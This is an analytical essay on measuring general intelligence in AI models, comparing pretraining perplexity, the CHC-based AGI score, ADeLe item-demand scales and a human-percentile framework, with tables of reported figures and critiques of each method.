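The reply works as long as developers keep making models in roughly the same way, because the correlations come from past models. The explanations imply different results if the training changes. If a general ability causes the scores, practising skills specific to one test should leave the other scores unchanged, while anything that raises the general ability should raise them all. On Thomson's account, practice on one test helps another to the extent that the two share bonds. In the mutualism example, raising K₁ by 1 raises the first ability by 1.1 and the second by 0.33.

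Among general language models, a high score on grid puzzles might well predict good reading, but it wouldn't for VARC, a network trained only on grids. Researchers can't retrain children to find out which explanation is right, but they can train copies of a model on one kind of task and measure the gain on others. The results would be stronger evidence for or against a general ability than more correlations would.

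### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that doesn't use tasks. Before a language model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, it learns during pretraining to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge quantity of text. The model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

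The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. This is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, where perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain.

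In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure. He thinks most other techniques in AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since a program that assigns the next token a high probability needs fewer bits to store it. This is close to the idea behind Legg and Hutter's definition, in which the best agent favours short descriptions of what it has seen. Pachocki wants AI companies to compare perplexity and agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor their models well enough.

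Perplexity has an advantage over benchmarks because it has no pass mark. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. But one can't tell from a value of 0.76 what a model can do. In the discussion Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. People discovered the connection between loss and mathematical ability by testing the models on mathematics.

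Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. Most importantly, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. A limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

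Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The table gives the figures for four OpenAI models, as reported by The Rupture Brief and a Chinese technology column, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

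GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below o1 and o3 on the index, and those two had much more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points to the same pattern over a longer period, noting that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Kaplan's comparison tests one measure against another, and the index has its own weaknesses. Reinforcement learning often uses problems with checkable answers, like those in benchmarks, so part of o3's lead could come from training aimed at the tests. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because o3's lead over GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1 was too large to come from practice alone. Loss would have predicted almost no difference between the two models. Burnell and colleagues' 2023 results had already suggested this mismatch, because the models with instruction training were better at reasoning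 but worse at predicting text.

Losses from different companies aren't comparable either. Each company measures loss on its own private code, and some code is more predictable. Models also divide text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens has more to predict each time. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Measuring bits per byte of text instead of loss per token would remove the problem of differing tokens, and the text-prediction tests that Burnell and colleagues used are already scored this way.

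According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators could make the losses comparable by running every company's pretrained models on the same unseen text, but they would still need some kind of test to find out what reinforcement learning had added.

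## Tests built from an account of what each task demands

An evaluator who wants to find out what reinforcement learning has added to a model still has to choose the tests. Correlations between existing scores don't help much with that choice. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft and elsewhere, point out that factor analysis of those scores can't find an ability that every current model has, or that none has, because such an ability produces no variation in scores. They and several other groups therefore start by listing the abilities that tasks require, then build or choose tests to match.

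Such a list may be wrong, so it matters whether a test built from it predicts results on tasks that nobody used in building it, and whether any result would refute the list. Sühr and colleagues use personality tests to explain why refutability matters. Some researchers have reported that language models have human-like personalities, because the models' average scores are close to people's. Respondents to these tests rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5, and some statements are scored in reverse. A model that answers 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" gets 4 for one and 2 for the other. Its average is 3, close to the human average, although it has contradicted itself. Sühr and colleagues cite Paul Meehl, co-author of the 1955 paper on construct validity, who wanted theories to be "subjected to grave danger" by their tests.

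### A score from the map of human abilities

The best-known list of human mental abilities is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which summarises about a century of factor analysis. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and many narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a shape, at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow it to some extent.

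*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this theory into a score for machines. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". A system can earn up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
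| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the test's tasks and give examples, such as summarising a story from the day before or keeping a musical beat. Anyone can grade a system against those descriptions. Because the test has no fixed set of items, developers can't memorise the answers, but two graders may give the same system different totals.

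The website for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its score of 57% is poor evidence about current systems. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but checking this would require scores for newer models.

### What the theory leaves open

Psychologists classified human abilities long before anyone wanted to test a chatbot. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats fixing the ten domains in advance as a strength of the score. A system can't pass by doing well on only a few domains, and nobody can drop one after seeing the results. But the theory doesn't determine how to adapt the tests for machines, how much each should count, or what score is enough.

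Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. The theory might favour unequal weights, since reasoning reflects the general factor in people more strongly than speed does. GPT-5 would score 68% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half of the total weight, and about 49% if they made up only 15%. It would still beat GPT-4 with any weights, because it does at least as well on all ten abilities, but how far it falls short of 100% depends heavily on the weights, which the theory doesn't specify.

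Adding the ten results together is also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part, but in a sum, skill at mathematics can make up for a lack of memory. If the score were the lowest of the ten results, as the engine comparison suggests, both models would get 0. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend publishing all ten results along with the total.

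### Whether a map of people fits machines

The main objection is that human abilities may not be the right categories for machines. Sühr and colleagues argue that a human trait summarises behaviour shaped by bodies and social life, so it may have no counterpart in a language model, even if the model answers the test questions well. Ilić and Gignac could not fit the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to language models' scores, which is some evidence for this. The two sides overlap, though, since Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both *A Definition of AGI* and the paper that calls for an end to testing AI with human tests.

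*AI Evaluation* (2014) observes that the broad human abilities roughly match the subjects in an AI textbook, such as reasoning, learning and perception. This match is weak support for the map, because AI researchers named many of those subjects after human abilities.

A better reply is that the score doesn't depend on machines being organised like people. If AGI means doing what an educated adult can do, then a list of what adults can do is a sensible checklist, however the machine does it. But in people, narrow abilities are correlated, so a psychologist can test a few of them and infer the rest. If they aren't correlated in machines, a system that passes the listed tasks has shown only that it can do those tasks and very similar ones.

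The essay *a bad definition of agi* raises the separate problem of what counts as part of the machine. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for using a system's strength to cover a weakness, such as keeping a whole project in working memory because the system can't store anything permanently. According to the essay, they switched off external tools for the long-term memory tests, so GPT-5's score of zero was no surprise. But they let the model reason in writing before answering, which arguably uses a strength in language to cover a weakness in logic. The essay finds no clear rule for allowing written reasoning while forbidding external tools.

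Hendrycks and colleagues answer that long working memories take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The claim that they fail is a prediction, and it could turn out to be false. METR's time horizon for the best public models is 27 hours, which is already more than three working days. To test the prediction, someone would have to grade one of those models on storing memories. If it still scores zero, that score matters less than Hendrycks and colleagues thought, but if the score has risen, the prediction still stands.

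Apart from that prediction, the score does poorly on both criteria. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't test whether the score predicts performance on other tasks, and they say it isn't a direct predictor of automation.

### Rating the items instead of the models

Another approach starts from what each test item demands of whoever tries to solve it. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take this approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using a method they call ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in the journal *Nature* in April 2026. Hernández-Orallo had also helped to create the C-test of letter sequences in 1998.

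ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 to an open-ended "5+". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two measure how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers left out working memory and processing speed, which they consider uninformative about AI systems. *A Definition of AGI* draws on the same psychology but gives those two abilities a combined 20 of the 100 points in its score.

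In one logic puzzle, every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E, and the solver must work out that nothing follows about how As relate to Es. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an item like this might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. A rater chooses the level by comparing the item with a written description of each level and three examples.

They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks in this way, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample, and their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus the five people reached after discussion.

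The next step is to test a model and plot its success against the demand on one scale. For knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues kept only the 3,785 items on which no other demand was higher. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The curve crossed 50% at a demand of 4.3, so 4.3 is the model's ability on that scale. Item response theory defines ability the same way, but here the result doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

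The ability score also depends much less than the percentage solved on the mix of easy and hard items. Llama solved 62% of the 3,785 items. If someone added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items, that percentage would fall below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level and its ability score of 4.3 would stay the same.

Repeating this for all 18 scales gives the model's ability profile, which one can compare with an item's demands. Suppose a model's ability in logical reasoning is 3 and the slope of its curve is 1.5. Its chance of solving the puzzle about As and Es, which demands 4, is

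P = 1 / (1 + exp(1.5 × (4 − 3))) = 18%

provided that nothing else about the puzzle is beyond it. A model with an ability of 5 and the same slope would have a chance of 82%. If both failed a different puzzle that also required university chemistry, their profiles might reveal that chemistry was the obstacle.

The profiles of 15 models fitted this kind of explanation fairly well. Larger models had more knowledge, while those trained to reason at length did better in logic, mathematics and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is less certain because only about 300 items tested it.

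The profiles separate abilities less well than they appear to, because the items kept for measuring one demand can be equally high on others. A model with little knowledge may therefore fail many items rated 4 for reasoning because they are also rated 4 for knowledge, and so appear to reason badly.

The strongest models are also hard to measure, because they often solve more than half of even the hardest items. To make every curve fall, Zhou and colleagues added an imaginary point at level 20, where every model fails, and gave it half the total weight in the fit. Ability scores above 5 therefore depend partly on that assumption. The researchers say their scales do not saturate, which is true in that a scale can always go higher, but a set of items can still become too easy. They admit to having very few good items at level 5 or above.

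The ADeLe Team also used ADeLe to check 14 benchmarks, comparing the abilities their makers claimed to measure with those the items demanded. Of all the abilities either claimed or measured for a benchmark, at most 40% were both, and for nine of the benchmarks none were. One of the nine is the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which suggests that the standard is strict.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

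To test the predictive power of their ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees, for each of the 15 models. It predicted from an item's 19 numbers whether the model would solve it. They compared this with two predictors that use the text of the question: a random forest that used averaged numerical representations of the words, and a small Llama model with extra training for the task.

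The table gives two results for each predictor. The first is the probability that the predictor assigns a higher chance of success to an item the model solved than to one it failed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second is the typical gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual success rates.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word representations | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
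| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| Items from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the trained Llama at telling solved items from failed ones. They outperform it on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a predictor can't rely on patterns specific to one test. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect something that makes items hard in general.

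The evidence is weaker for strong models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.83 and the trained Llama 0.74 when predicting GPT-4o's results, but the scores were 0.710 and 0.704 for o1, the most accurate model in the study. The success rates predicted from the ratings were still much closer to o1's real ones than the trained Llama's predictions were. Zhou and colleagues attribute the narrow gap to a shortage of hard items, which is plausible, but models have improved a lot since o1. Another team would need to repeat the experiment with current models and harder items to show that the advantage remains.

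Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. In the preprint, the predictor scores 0.88 for GPT-4o on new items from familiar tasks, 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks. These scores measure how well the predictor ranks items, not the percentage of its predictions that are right.

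### The raters' intuitions

The ratings may bring back the guesswork that the theory was meant to remove. A rater judges what an item demands by thinking about how a person would solve it. In 2010 a careful rater might have agreed with the designers of the Winograd challenge that its sentences require common sense. Agreement between GPT-4o and people doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because GPT-4o learned from what people write and may share their assumptions.

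Zhou and colleagues have a strong reply to anyone who thinks the ratings are arbitrary, because they checked them against results. If a demand had nothing to do with what makes items hard for machines, success wouldn't fall as the demand rose, and the ratings wouldn't help with unfamiliar benchmarks.

It is a weaker defence of the particular list of abilities. In the preprint, a predictor that used only the six most informative scales did almost as well as one that used them all. The ADeLe Team say the initial choice of list is "not that relevant", provided that researchers test which parts of it predict results. That is sensible advice for building a predictor, but if several different lists predict equally well, good predictions can't show that any one of them describes the abilities a model has.

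A result could refute ADeLe as a method of prediction, for instance if its ratings stopped beating the text-based predictors on new benchmarks. To test its list of abilities, researchers could rewrite items to raise one demand while keeping the others fixed, perhaps by adding steps to the logic puzzle, and check whether each model's success falls as its curve for logical reasoning implies. If success fell just as much for models with high reasoning ability as for models with low ability, the scale would be measuring something else.

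Two papers from 2026 build on ADeLe. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* uses it in work on propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tries to express the levels in human terms, using items with known human success rates, for example from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. Since the people who took these tests don't represent the world's population, a language model helps estimate how that population would do. The human comparison makes the levels easier to interpret, but the estimate adds another judgement by a language model.

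### Starting with people

Ryan Burnell, who led the 2023 factor analysis of 29 language models, has since worked at Google DeepMind on a framework that compares machines directly with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. One co-author, Shane Legg, tried with Hutter in 2007 to define intelligence in a single formula.

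The framework has ten categories, as does *A Definition of AGI*, but only one covers memory, compared with three in that paper. It doesn't count speed as a faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues also test the whole system with its built-in tools, so they wouldn't rule out a search engine as a contortion. They accept that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, which is awkward because it's like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

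They want to give secret tests of every faculty to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate what percentage of those people each AI system beats. Percentiles put scores on attention and reasoning in the same units without requiring them to be added together.

The percentiles still need careful reading, because most people would not beat the median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless describe a system that does so as matching at least half of the people in the sample. If people's scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten.

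The framework has no results yet that could confirm or refute it, since the profiles in the paper belong to imaginary systems and many of the tests don't exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (March 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where the gaps are largest, including learning and attention. The main hypothesis is that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is hard to refute, and finding such a task would only weakly support it, because almost any system fails at something most people can do.

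A more radical proposal leaves out the list of faculties. Its supporters would develop an intelligence test on people before giving it to AI systems, because we have better intuitions about which people are intelligent than about which machines are. They have built a game in which the player studies the sky of an invented universe and works out its laws of physics.

They are right to want the whole distribution of human scores instead of one figure for "human performance". Suppose people average 50 on a test and a model scores 60. If the standard deviation is 5, the model beats about 98% of people, but if it is 25, the model beats only about 66%. So far, very little human data exists for the game, because it can take 5 to 50 hours to play.

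Supporters argue that a test that fully measures intelligence in people, and nothing else, must also work for machines. But trying a test only on people can't easily show that it measures nothing else. For example, a designer who had tried the hundred-item addition test only on children would have had no reason to worry that a machine could pass it with a lookup table.

The evidence for the game is that it ranks people and models roughly as its designers expected. If it hadn't, they could have changed either the game or their opinion of the models, so a surprising ranking would not have refuted much. They could test the game more strictly by publishing a ranking of new models and predicting, before anyone runs the tests, which models will do better on a set of unfamiliar tasks.
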